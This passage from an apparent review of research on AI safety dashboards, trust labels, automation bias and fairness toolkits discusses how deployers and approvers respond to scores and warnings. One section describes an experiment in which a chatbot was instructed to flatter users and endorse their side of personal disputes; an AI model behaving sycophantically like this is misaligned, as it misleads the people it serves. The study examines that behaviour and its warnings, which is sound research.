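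The best evidence that a summary can help compliance staff comes from a study of cards rather than dashboards. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report. The 235 participants included 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. The quality of the compliance experts' work on the study's tasks was rated 3.59 on average with the card and 2.31 with the report. They also finished in about seven and a half minutes with the card instead of ten with the report, and rated the card's usability at 69 out of 100 and the report's at 58.

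That is a large improvement, and these participants resembled VERA's intended users much more than VERA's own participants did. It counts against the view that non-specialists always need the full document, since busy readers may never reach some of the facts in a long report. One compliance expert said the card "conveyed the gist of the AI system". But the tasks did not include deciding whether to deploy a system, and the gist may not be enough for that decision if the card omits a detail that carries the main risk.

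Specialists are less hopeful about model cards. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), every expert interviewed doubted that an analyst without their training would understand a model card or know how to act on it, and six stressed that readers would need specific guidance. These doubts are predictions rather than results from testing non-experts. They are also compatible with the good results for the impact card, because a summary of risks and benefits requires less technical knowledge than a model card.

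### How a stated accuracy affects trust

Deployers who have not yet used a system have little besides its published results to judge it by. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how much one such result, a model's stated accuracy, affects trust. They asked people online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then switch to it. Some people received no accuracy figure for the model, while others read that it had been right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of earlier cases. The model's predictions were the same for everyone.

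In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, those who saw a stated accuracy of 90 or 95 percent followed the model more often than those who saw a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it (η² = 0.061) and 4.9 percent of the variation in the trust they reported. These effects are modest, but they came from changing only one number. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

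Halfway through, all participants learned how often they and the model had been right. For every participant, the model had been right 80 percent of the time. After this feedback, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in switching. Even participants who had been told the model was 95 percent accurate agreed with it more often after seeing the 80 percent figure, probably because it had been more accurate than they were. Only 3.4 percent of participants had been at least as accurate as the model.

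Higher trust was justified here because nearly everyone would have done better by following the model. The low figures did more harm than the high ones because they encouraged people to rely on their own weaker judgment. The same high figure would have misled people if the model had been worse.

Experience with a model weakens the effect of its published accuracy figure but doesn't reliably remove it. In Yin and colleagues' second experiment, 757 people read that a model's accuracy was either 60 or 90 percent. In the first half, one group saw a model that was right only 55 percent of the time, and the other saw one that was always right. After people had seen these results, the stated figure still made a detectable difference to trust in the model that was always right, but not in the weaker one. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were further apart, at 50 and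 90 percent, and they affected trust even among people who had seen the model do badly.

These participants got feedback after 20 predictions. A deployer may wait years for comparable feedback on safety, because serious failures are rare. Until then, the published score could keep the stronger influence it had at the start of the experiments.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people who tried to detect deception with a machine's help were more likely to trust its predictions when they were given any accuracy figure than when they were given none. Even a figure of 50 percent had this effect, though guessing can achieve that when there are two possible answers. Explaining the accuracy as a number of correct answers out of a total almost removed the effect of the 50 percent figure.

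If that result held generally, a mediocre safety score could reassure people more than a blank space would. But Yin and colleagues found that people shown a figure of 60 or 70 percent behaved much like those shown none. The two studies used different tasks, and neither used safety scores. In both, higher figures tended to produce more trust, but the results differ on whether a poor figure produces any.

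### Labels that vouch for a system

A trust label replaces the figures with someone's assurance that a system has passed a check. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this makes people trust the system more. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 in Switzerland about labels for audited AI. The labels increased trust and willingness to use AI. In a 2024 experiment, Wischnewski and colleagues found no effect on trust.

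*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wischnewski and colleagues interpreted their result using the idea of a "trust tipping point", which holds that a label helps most when people find a system moderately trustworthy. On this view, a label adds little when people already trust the system and may not overcome strong distrust. This could reconcile the two results, but fitting both is weaker evidence for the idea than an experiment designed to test it would be.

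*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much to let a financial adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no stated quality check. A second had one with a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know from car safety checks. A third had one with a mathematical proof guaranteeing that it worked correctly, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

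| | No stated check | Certificate | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI adviser (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Feeling of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

The assurances had no detectable effect on trust (η² = 0.003) or on the amount invested (η² = 0.003, p = 0.54). The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 in the other two AI groups, but a test suited to comparing medians found no significant difference either. People who trusted their adviser more invested more.

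The labels made people feel they knew more about how the adviser worked (η² = 0.038), but the added text described the checks, not how the adviser picked investments. Tausch and colleagues did not test what people knew, so participants may not have understood the adviser any better. A safety dashboard with the same effect would be a problem even if trust did not change, because a manager who feels well informed has less reason to ask the engineer what the tests left out.

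People can also misunderstand what a label covers. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, an early seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it raised people's expectations of the products. In the adviser experiment, the certificate's description included a warning that certification did not ensure the AI worked correctly, which may be one reason the certificate did not raise trust.

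The wording of a label seems to matter little. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about driving assistance. The word made no difference to judgments about specific situations, such as whether the AI was to blame for a poor outcome. People who read "trustworthy" expected the technology to be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill, but these were the only two differences among 13 comparisons. The experiment had no group without a label, so it cannot show whether either word is better than none.

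Practitioners may like labels because labels help them decide quickly, which has little to do with trust. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 practitioners labels for image-recognition models, designed like the energy labels on household appliances. One software developer said that the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately". Interviewees also gave more weight to energy use after seeing it on the label. A safety label might similarly draw attention to the risks it displays and away from those it omits, but the interviews did not test that, because the labels covered only efficiency and performance. The interviews recorded the opinions of people who had answered a public call, most of whom already built AI systems.

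### Warnings that change opinions

If scores and labels can make people too confident, a warning might correct this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real dispute they had had with someone. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, which made it sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people even when they were wrong.

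One group saw no warning, and three others each saw a different banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. The second warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and reported how far they thought they were in the right and whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

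The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the banner and the kind of trust. At the upper end, the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot less than about 57 percent of people who saw no warning did. Participants also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they were or whether they meant to repair the relationship.

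| Effect compared with no warning, in standard deviations | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief of being in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

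The title slightly overstates the contrast. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided to treat an effect as negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The two warnings about flattery produced four results on people's own behaviour, and only the stronger warning's effect on the intention to repair met that standard. The warnings might have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by as much as 0.20, about the size of the largest effect on trust. The experiment therefore shows that the warnings lowered opinions of the chatbot, but it doesn't establish that they left its influence unchanged.

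The comparison with dashboards is loose, because reading a safety score is different from discussing a personal quarrel with a flattering chatbot. Still, a caveat beside the score could fail in the same way. A manager might read it, trust the score less, and approve the system anyway. Someone who only asked managers how much they trusted the score would then wrongly conclude that the caveat had worked.

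### Scores and the choice between systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people choose between AI systems. Participants worked through tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and each time they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Every system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which stood for how well it would cope with new cases. Depending on their group, participants saw neither score, only the accuracy score, or both. The experiment also varied how many of the ten systems were bad.

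Without any scores, people used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. People who saw only the accuracy score handed over about as many decisions to AI as people who saw no scores, but they performed better because they often avoided the bad systems. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when bad systems were common.

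This is good evidence that a summary can be incomplete without misleading people. Participants were better off with the accuracy score than without it, even though it left out half of what determined a system's quality. But the conditions were favourable. The hidden half mattered less when most systems were good, and a deployer usually doesn't know how many of the available systems have a defect the score misses. The score also measured something participants needed for their task, whereas a test of how a system handles harmful requests may have little to do with a lender's main risk.

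The researchers showed people both scores only where bad systems were common. These people avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58 percent of decisions, although the systems they chose were right 90 percent of the time. As a result, they earned around 20 percent less than they could have by always delegating. They had too little confidence, and seeing both scores did not fix this. They performed about as well as people who saw only the accuracy score in a setting where few systems were bad.

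*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined whether better documentation affects real downloads. An employee of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads with those of similar models that remained poorly documented. The results differed between two batches of models, and the sample was small, so it remains unclear how much a better card affects people's choices. Downloads also don't measure deployment, since many people try a model without ever deploying it.

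### What each study measured

No study here measured all four outcomes in the table below, and none followed a real decision to deploy an AI system based on a safety score. The table omits the interviews in *Interactive Model Cards* and by Fischer and colleagues because they recorded only opinions. A dash means that an outcome was not among a study's main results.

| Study | Facts | Trust | Choice | How the choice turned out |
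|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quériaux and colleagues | Tested | – | – | – |
| Emmerson and colleagues | Self-rated | – | – | – |
| *Impact Assessment Card* | Quality of work on set tasks | – | – | – |
| Yin and colleagues | – | Reported trust and following the model | – | – |
| *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* | – | Following the machine | – | Accuracy of people's answers |
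| Scharowski and colleagues | – | Reported trust | Intentions only | – |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | – | Reported trust | – | – |
| Tausch and colleagues | Self-rated | Reported trust | Imaginary investment | – |
| Dorsch and Deroy | – | Reported trust | Intentions only | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | – | Reported trust | Intentions only | – |
| Erlei and colleagues | – | – | Which system, if any, to use | Performance on the tasks |
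| *What's documented in AI?* | – | – | Downloads | – |

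## How a green result changes the decision to deploy

A green result is evidence about a system, so it should change an approver's estimate of the risk. How much it should change depends on what share of candidate systems are bad, what share of those the dashboard flags, and what share of sound systems it flags by mistake. Suppose 20 of every 100 candidates would fail in a way the deployer could not accept, and the dashboard flags 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound ones.

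| | Flagged | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A green result usefully halves the risk, but eight of the 80 green systems, or 10 percent, would still fail. These figures are only an illustration, and few deployers will know the real ones for their own dashboard.

The starting risk of failure matters as much as the colour. A system that would fail gets a green result 40 percent of the time and a sound one 90 percent of the time, so green multiplies the odds of failure by 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. This lowers a 5 percent risk to 2.3 percent, and a 50 percent risk, which an untried kind of system might have, to 31 percent.

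A green result doesn't change the risk of a failure that the tests don't cover. If 20 of 100 systems would fail in such a way and the dashboard flags 10 percent of both failing and sound systems, 18 failing systems and 72 sound ones get a green result. The risk among green systems is then 18/90, or 20 percent, the same as before the test. Most deployers face a mixture of covered and uncovered failures. If the tests cover the faults of only ten of the 20 failing systems and flag six of those ten, 13 of the 85 green systems would fail, or about 15 percent.

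A manager who treated these risks as close to zero would be overconfident. A green result would lower a 20 percent risk to 1 percent only if the dashboard flagged about 96 percent of failing systems and its tests covered every kind of failure that matters.

### When 10 percent is still too high

Whether to launch with a 10 percent risk of failure depends on how much a failure and a delay would each cost. Suppose a failure would cost €2 million and a delay for further review would cost €100,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the review would find every remaining fault and that dropping a bad system costs nothing extra. Launching now has an expected cost of 10 percent of €2 million, or €200,000, so waiting is cheaper.

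In general, waiting is worthwhile if

p × r × F > D

where p is the risk of failure, r is the share of failures the review would catch, F is the cost of a failure and D is the cost of the delay. With a perfect review, the break-even risk in this example is 5 percent. If the review would catch only half of the failures, the break-even risk rises to 10 percent and the decision becomes a toss-up.

The risk was 20 percent before the green result and remained above the 5 percent threshold after it. The result was informative, but it should not have changed the decision. A manager who reads green as a 1 percent risk would estimate an expected loss of €20,000 and launch.

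If a failure would cost only €500,000, launching at a 10 percent risk carries an expected loss of €50,000, half the €100,000 cost of the delay. Even a well-calibrated manager would then launch, so approving a green system does not by itself show false confidence. But if a failure would mostly hurt patients or loan applicants, a manager who counts only the organisation's costs will tolerate too much risk, even if they understand the score perfectly.

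### What happens when the search stops

A green result can also make the approver look less hard for problems. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a manager never asks about bias because the gauge is green. It also leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite contradictory evidence, as when a manager approves a green system despite alarming complaints from a pilot project.

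Suppose the approver, reviewing without a dashboard, would catch half of the 20 failures, and that the review and the dashboard catch failures independently.

| Failures missed, out of 20 | The tests cover the failure | The tests do not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 10 | 10 |
| Dashboard alone | 8 | 18 |
| Both | 4 | 9 |

A dashboard's value depends partly on whether people keep looking for failures after they have seen it. It helps a great deal with the failures it covers when it is added to the existing review. If it replaces that review, it helps a little with those failures and leaves deployers much worse off with the rest.

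*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes experiments that tested this in simulated flight. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one of them in 1999. In it, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

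| Average number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of 88 where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, against 3 percent for those without it. Nearly a quarter followed the wrong instructions all six times. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, because they gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the aid was a success. That may be right if the errors are small and about equally serious, but not if one of the missed events is a crash.

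The students made these errors by relying on the aid to check for them, even though they underrated it. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66), though these correlations do not show whether the feeling caused the errors.

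### Training, a second person and accountability

Organisations often respond to this kind of risk by adding a second reviewer or an instruction to check. Skitka tested both with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received a reminder to verify with every instruction from the aid. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did the reminder or telling students in training that they must verify the aid's instructions.

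Students given training that explained omission and commission errors did make fewer commission errors than those given ordinary training (2.59 against 3.84 out of six), but just as many omission errors. This may be because learning about the bias prompts people to question an instruction they see, and an omission error involves no instruction. For a deployer, this suggests that a second signature is weak protection if both people read the same slide. The comparison is imperfect because the second student also had to solve multiplication problems, while a bank's risk staff are employed to review.

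People might make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence or because they look and discount it. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine an aircraft with engine trouble. A computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and the students learned how reliable each source was. With both sources equally visible, they showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever was more reliable. This suggests that the errors in the simulator came from not looking. If so, putting contrary evidence beside a green result should help, at least when the reader knows how reliable each one is.

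Organisations rely most on accountability as a remedy, since the people who approve a system normally answer for it. In a follow-up to the flight experiments, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulator, they found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but that finding came from a later analysis of the same data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

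A signature on an approval form imposes accountability from outside, as the researchers did with the pilots, so it may not make anyone check more. The effect also depends on what the manager is accountable for. If superiors ask about the launch date but never about the reasoning behind the approval, accountability gives the manager a reason to accept a green result quickly.

### How large the effect is

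Medical estimates of how much wrong automated advice affects decisions vary widely. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields and found that wrong advice from clinical decision aids raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 percent. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would otherwise be wrong 20 percent of the time would be wrong about 25 percent of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) repeats the figure but credits it to a later review, and describes the underlying research as limited.

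Some recent experiments with AI found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly.

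Experience therefore reduced the effect, but it remained large. The drop overstates the harm done by bad advice, though, because it is measured against good advice rather than no advice. The product was also imaginary, and a clinic would probably soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes pointing to relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

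Participants performed well if they showed high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. They did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. A 100 percent drop means that participants no longer told the two kinds of patient apart, and a larger drop means that they were more concerned about the patients who were not heading for an emergency.

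If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the AI would do more harm than good on average once between 31 and 41 percent of its predictions were bad. The average is a poor guide, though, because many slightly better ratings may not make up for one missed emergency.

The notes made little difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and people followed it even when the notes and the patient's data did not support it. This casts doubt on the idea that contrary evidence beside a gauge will correct a reader. Skitka's students weighed both sources sensibly, but they knew how reliable each was, whereas the nursing students had to judge for themselves whether the prediction fitted the patient. Morey and colleagues report that participants couldn't reliably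 tell right predictions from wrong ones, and don't attribute the errors to laziness. A deployer who sees a green gauge above a table of unfamiliar test results is in much the same position as the nursing students.

A green result may also be riskier than a red one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine labels a case as normal. Unlike a warning, an all-clear gives the reader nothing to investigate and suggests that the work is finished. On a safety dashboard, it is also the result that leads to deployment.

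Poor attention is only part of the explanation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review for the view that automation bias and complacency, which means being less vigilant about a system that usually works, share the same causes in how people pay attention and make decisions. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, but that putting more effort into checking reduces errors. They also report that people are more likely to trust an output too much when it is hard to check.

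Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance". They argue that such terms can reflect a misunderstanding of why people make these errors, which may lead organisations to choose training or new procedures that don't address every cause. Telling an approver to trust the dashboard less would not help if the approver missed a problem because the dashboard drew attention elsewhere, or because the approver had no other source to check.

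### Ignoring a useful warning

People also rely on automation too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this disuse, which false alarms often cause, and distinguishes it from misuse, meaning over-reliance. In the example at the start of this section, eight of the 20 flagged systems were sound, so 40 percent of the warnings were false alarms. If the systems improve until only 5 percent would fail, the dashboard flags 3 failing systems and 9.5 sound ones in every 100. About three-quarters of the warnings are then false alarms, although the tests are as good as before.

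A team that has seen several false alarms may start to doubt the warnings and overrule them. At the original failure rate this would be a serious mistake, because a flagged system has a 60 percent chance of failing, six times that of a green one. At the lower rate most warnings are false, but they are still useful, because a flagged system has a 24 percent chance of failing and a green one only 2.3 percent.

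Doctors showed both failures in one experiment, reported in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). They diagnosed 30 written cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After each case, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason then looked at cases where the AI had disagreed with the doctor's first diagnosis.

| | When trust was high | When trust was low | Otherwise |
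|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI diagnoses the doctors accepted | 26% | – | 8% |
| Correct AI diagnoses the doctors rejected | – | 68% | 40% |

Too little reliance was the more common failure in this experiment. Even when their trust was not low, the doctors rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice when their trust was highest. Each condition had only 20 doctors, and the experiment did not control their trust, so something else about the cases or the doctors may explain part of the difference.

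*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that people frequently ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, write that research indicates people penalise algorithms more than humans for the same kind of imperfection. They reason that greater accountability could make this worse, because people who expect to answer for a decision look harder at an adviser's faults. An organisation that tries to correct false confidence by making managers fear blame could end up with managers who reject good systems or demand tests that cost more than they save.

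Rejecting a sound system can also harm people. If a hospital rejects one that would have caught medication errors, patients suffer those errors, but nobody will trace them to a red dashboard result. Harmful approvals are far more likely to be investigated than harmful rejections, which gives a cautious manager a reason to reject.

### From single cases to deployment decisions

These experiments tested how people respond to an aid that advises on one case at a time. None asked people to approve or reject an AI system based on a safety summary. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026) argues that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions even in its own domain. An approval meeting is even further from the situations that research has studied.

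Experiments may overstate automation bias because of who takes part in them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts working on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task, had no knowledge of it, and earned more by working fast.

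The mammogram study is a strong counterexample, since radiologists were badly misled on the kind of work they normally do. Still, incentives probably explain some of the differences between studies. Approvers fall somewhere in between, because they have a stake in the decision but often know little about AI testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and accountability, so no single error rate from aviation or medicine should be applied to deployment.

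Time pressure also differs. A student in the simulator had ten seconds to notice a gauge before it reset, and had to keep steering meanwhile. An approver may have days and can ask the engineer for the results, so errors from divided attention should be rarer. But time helps only if checking is feasible, and the managers at BNP Paribas had no easy way to trace a score to its tests. Checking is probably harder for an approver than for a pilot with a gauge in view, and Romeo and Conti connect difficulty of checking with undue trust.

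A manager who has promised a launch date may also want a green result. The people in the simulator had no such commitment. Romeo and Conti describe confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, as a further cause of inappropriate reliance. It could make managers accept a green result too readily and explain away a red one.

The largest difference is that a clinical aid predicts a patient's condition, while a safety score describes how an AI system behaved on a set of tests. A nurse could in principle learn to recognise when the aid wrongly predicts that a patient is stable, but a safety score can be entirely correct while the system fails at something else. The manager's mistake is then to extend a true result to risks the tests left out, and getting better at spotting wrong scores would not prevent it. The omission error from the flight experiments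 should carry over, because in both settings people stop searching where the display shows nothing.

Feedback may also affect how well people work with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people and AI working together with whichever of them did better alone. Only ten of the studies gave participants the correct answers as they went along. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do 0.30 standard deviations better, but that estimate is uncertain enough to include no benefit.

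None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. It should still concern approvers, who often get explanations without feedback. A dashboard may explain a score in detail, but the approver has no way to learn whether similar scores have been reliable.

The limited feedback managers get can mislead them. Suppose a manager approves four green systems a year, each with a 10 percent risk of failing, and that every failure becomes known within the year. The chance that none of the four fails is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. After two years and eight approvals, the chance of a clean record is still 43 percent. Many managers would therefore see only successes and conclude that green means safe. Even more would do so if failures took longer to appear.

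## How practitioners use fairness and safety toolkits

A green result depends on choices made before the approver sees it, such as what to measure and which figures to report. Fairness toolkits are a good place to study this because researchers have interviewed the people who make such choices and watched some of them work. Most of these people build models for a living, so the studies also show how far technical skill protects against false confidence.

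### One shortlist, three answers

A fairness toolkit consists mainly of metrics, which measure unequal treatment between groups, and mitigation algorithms, which change the data, the training or the model's outputs to improve those measurements. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms.

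Suppose an employer tests a model that shortlists job applicants, using past applicants from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 40 | 20 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 | 15 |
| All shortlisted | 50 | 35 |

The model shortlists 50 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B. The ratio of these selection rates, which data scientists call disparate impact, is 35/50, or 0.70. The model fails because this is below the common threshold of 0.80, a rule of thumb from US hiring guidance.

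A different metric, equal opportunity, compares shortlisting rates among qualified applicants only. The model shortlists 40 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 of the 25 in group B, which is 80 percent of each, so it satisfies the metric exactly. But 80 percent of the people shortlisted from group A are qualified, compared with 57 percent from group B, so the groups look unequal again on that measure.

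Mitigation doesn't remove the conflict. Shortlisting five more people from group B would raise the ratio to 40/50, or 0.80, which meets the threshold. If all five are qualified, the model shortlists every qualified person in group B but only 80 percent of those in group A, so it no longer satisfies equal opportunity. If none of them is qualified, the model shortlists 27 percent of the unqualified people in group B but only 20 percent of those in group A. When one group has a larger share of qualified people, a model can have equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it shortlists qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless for identifying qualified people.

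The right metric depends on facts that aren't in the table. If "qualified" means that past managers gave someone a good rating, and those managers underrated people in group B, then equal opportunity repeats their bias and the ratio is the better warning. If the ratings are sound, equal opportunity is better justified. A toolkit can't determine whether the ratings are sound, so the employer could present either a fail or a perfect pass, both correctly calculated.

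### Plots that specialists could not explain

Interpretability tools are closely related to fairness toolkits. They plot how each piece of information about a person affects a model's predictions, so that data scientists can catch faults before deployment. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether the plots help data scientists do this. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work and built those problems into a task for 11 others.

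The task used US census data from 1994 and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling gaps in data. This produced a false spike in the predictions at that age. Each participant received a question about how age related to income, a tutorial, and one of two widely used tools. Only four of the 11 participants identified the problem.

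| Problem | Participants who identified it, of 11 |
|---|---|
| One type of job recorded under three names | 1 |
| The same information in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| How to improve the model, given 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |

Nearly all participants answered the question about 1994 data, which requires no plot. They succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts on the four faults in the first rows of the table, even though the researchers named the affected columns, which a data scientist at work would first have to identify.

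Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. They concluded that people trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools produced plots and were publicly available, and that few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing suspicious signs, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do so. Deploying a model despite warning signs resembles the commission errors people made in the flight simulator, though these participants were specialists and their task did not involve resetting gauges.

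The plots helped some participants find some faults, and participants did better with one tool than with the other. Nobody worked without a tool, so the 11 observations do not show whether the plots made people worse at finding faults or just did not help them enough.

### Fitting the problem to the toolkit

Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. They first built a model to help Portuguese secondary schools decide which pupils needed extra tutoring. The practitioners then explored AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, chose one, and tried to assess and improve the model's fairness while thinking aloud.

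Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five switched to sorting people into categories because both toolkits supported that better. One switched because it was easier to follow Fairlearn's example. Only two people in the study objected that a toolkit should not determine the type of model. The change could matter to a school with few tutoring hours, because a predicted grade distinguishes a pupil who is slightly behind from one who is far behind, while a yes-or-no prediction may put both in the same category.

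Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether the remaining columns might reveal the same information. In hiring data, for example, a women's college or a gap in employment can indicate an applicant's sex even after the sex column is removed. Participants made this mistake while preparing their data. The toolkits did not cause it, but toolkits offer little help at that stage.

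Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason through what a particular metric or sensitive feature would imply for the pupils. Programmers often copy examples, usually without harm, but those who copy a fairness example also adopt someone else's decision about what fairness means.

The participants had only about half an hour to explore the toolkits, and this time limit encouraged shortcuts. Their normal working conditions may not be much better. Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 56 of whom completed at least part of the survey. Of the 24 who answered the relevant question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with such problems.

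Fairlearn had a dashboard at the time, which its developers have since dropped. One participant, who disliked not being able to see what the toolkit was doing to the data, felt more at ease after seeing the dashboard, but had not yet checked whether its figures suited the task. Others valued it as a quick way to scan for problems or persuade managers, and one survey respondent wanted toolkits to produce scorecards for customers and investors. Some of the demand for simple summaries therefore comes from the people who run the tests, because a chart is the easiest way to get others' attention.

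### Running every metric and choosing one

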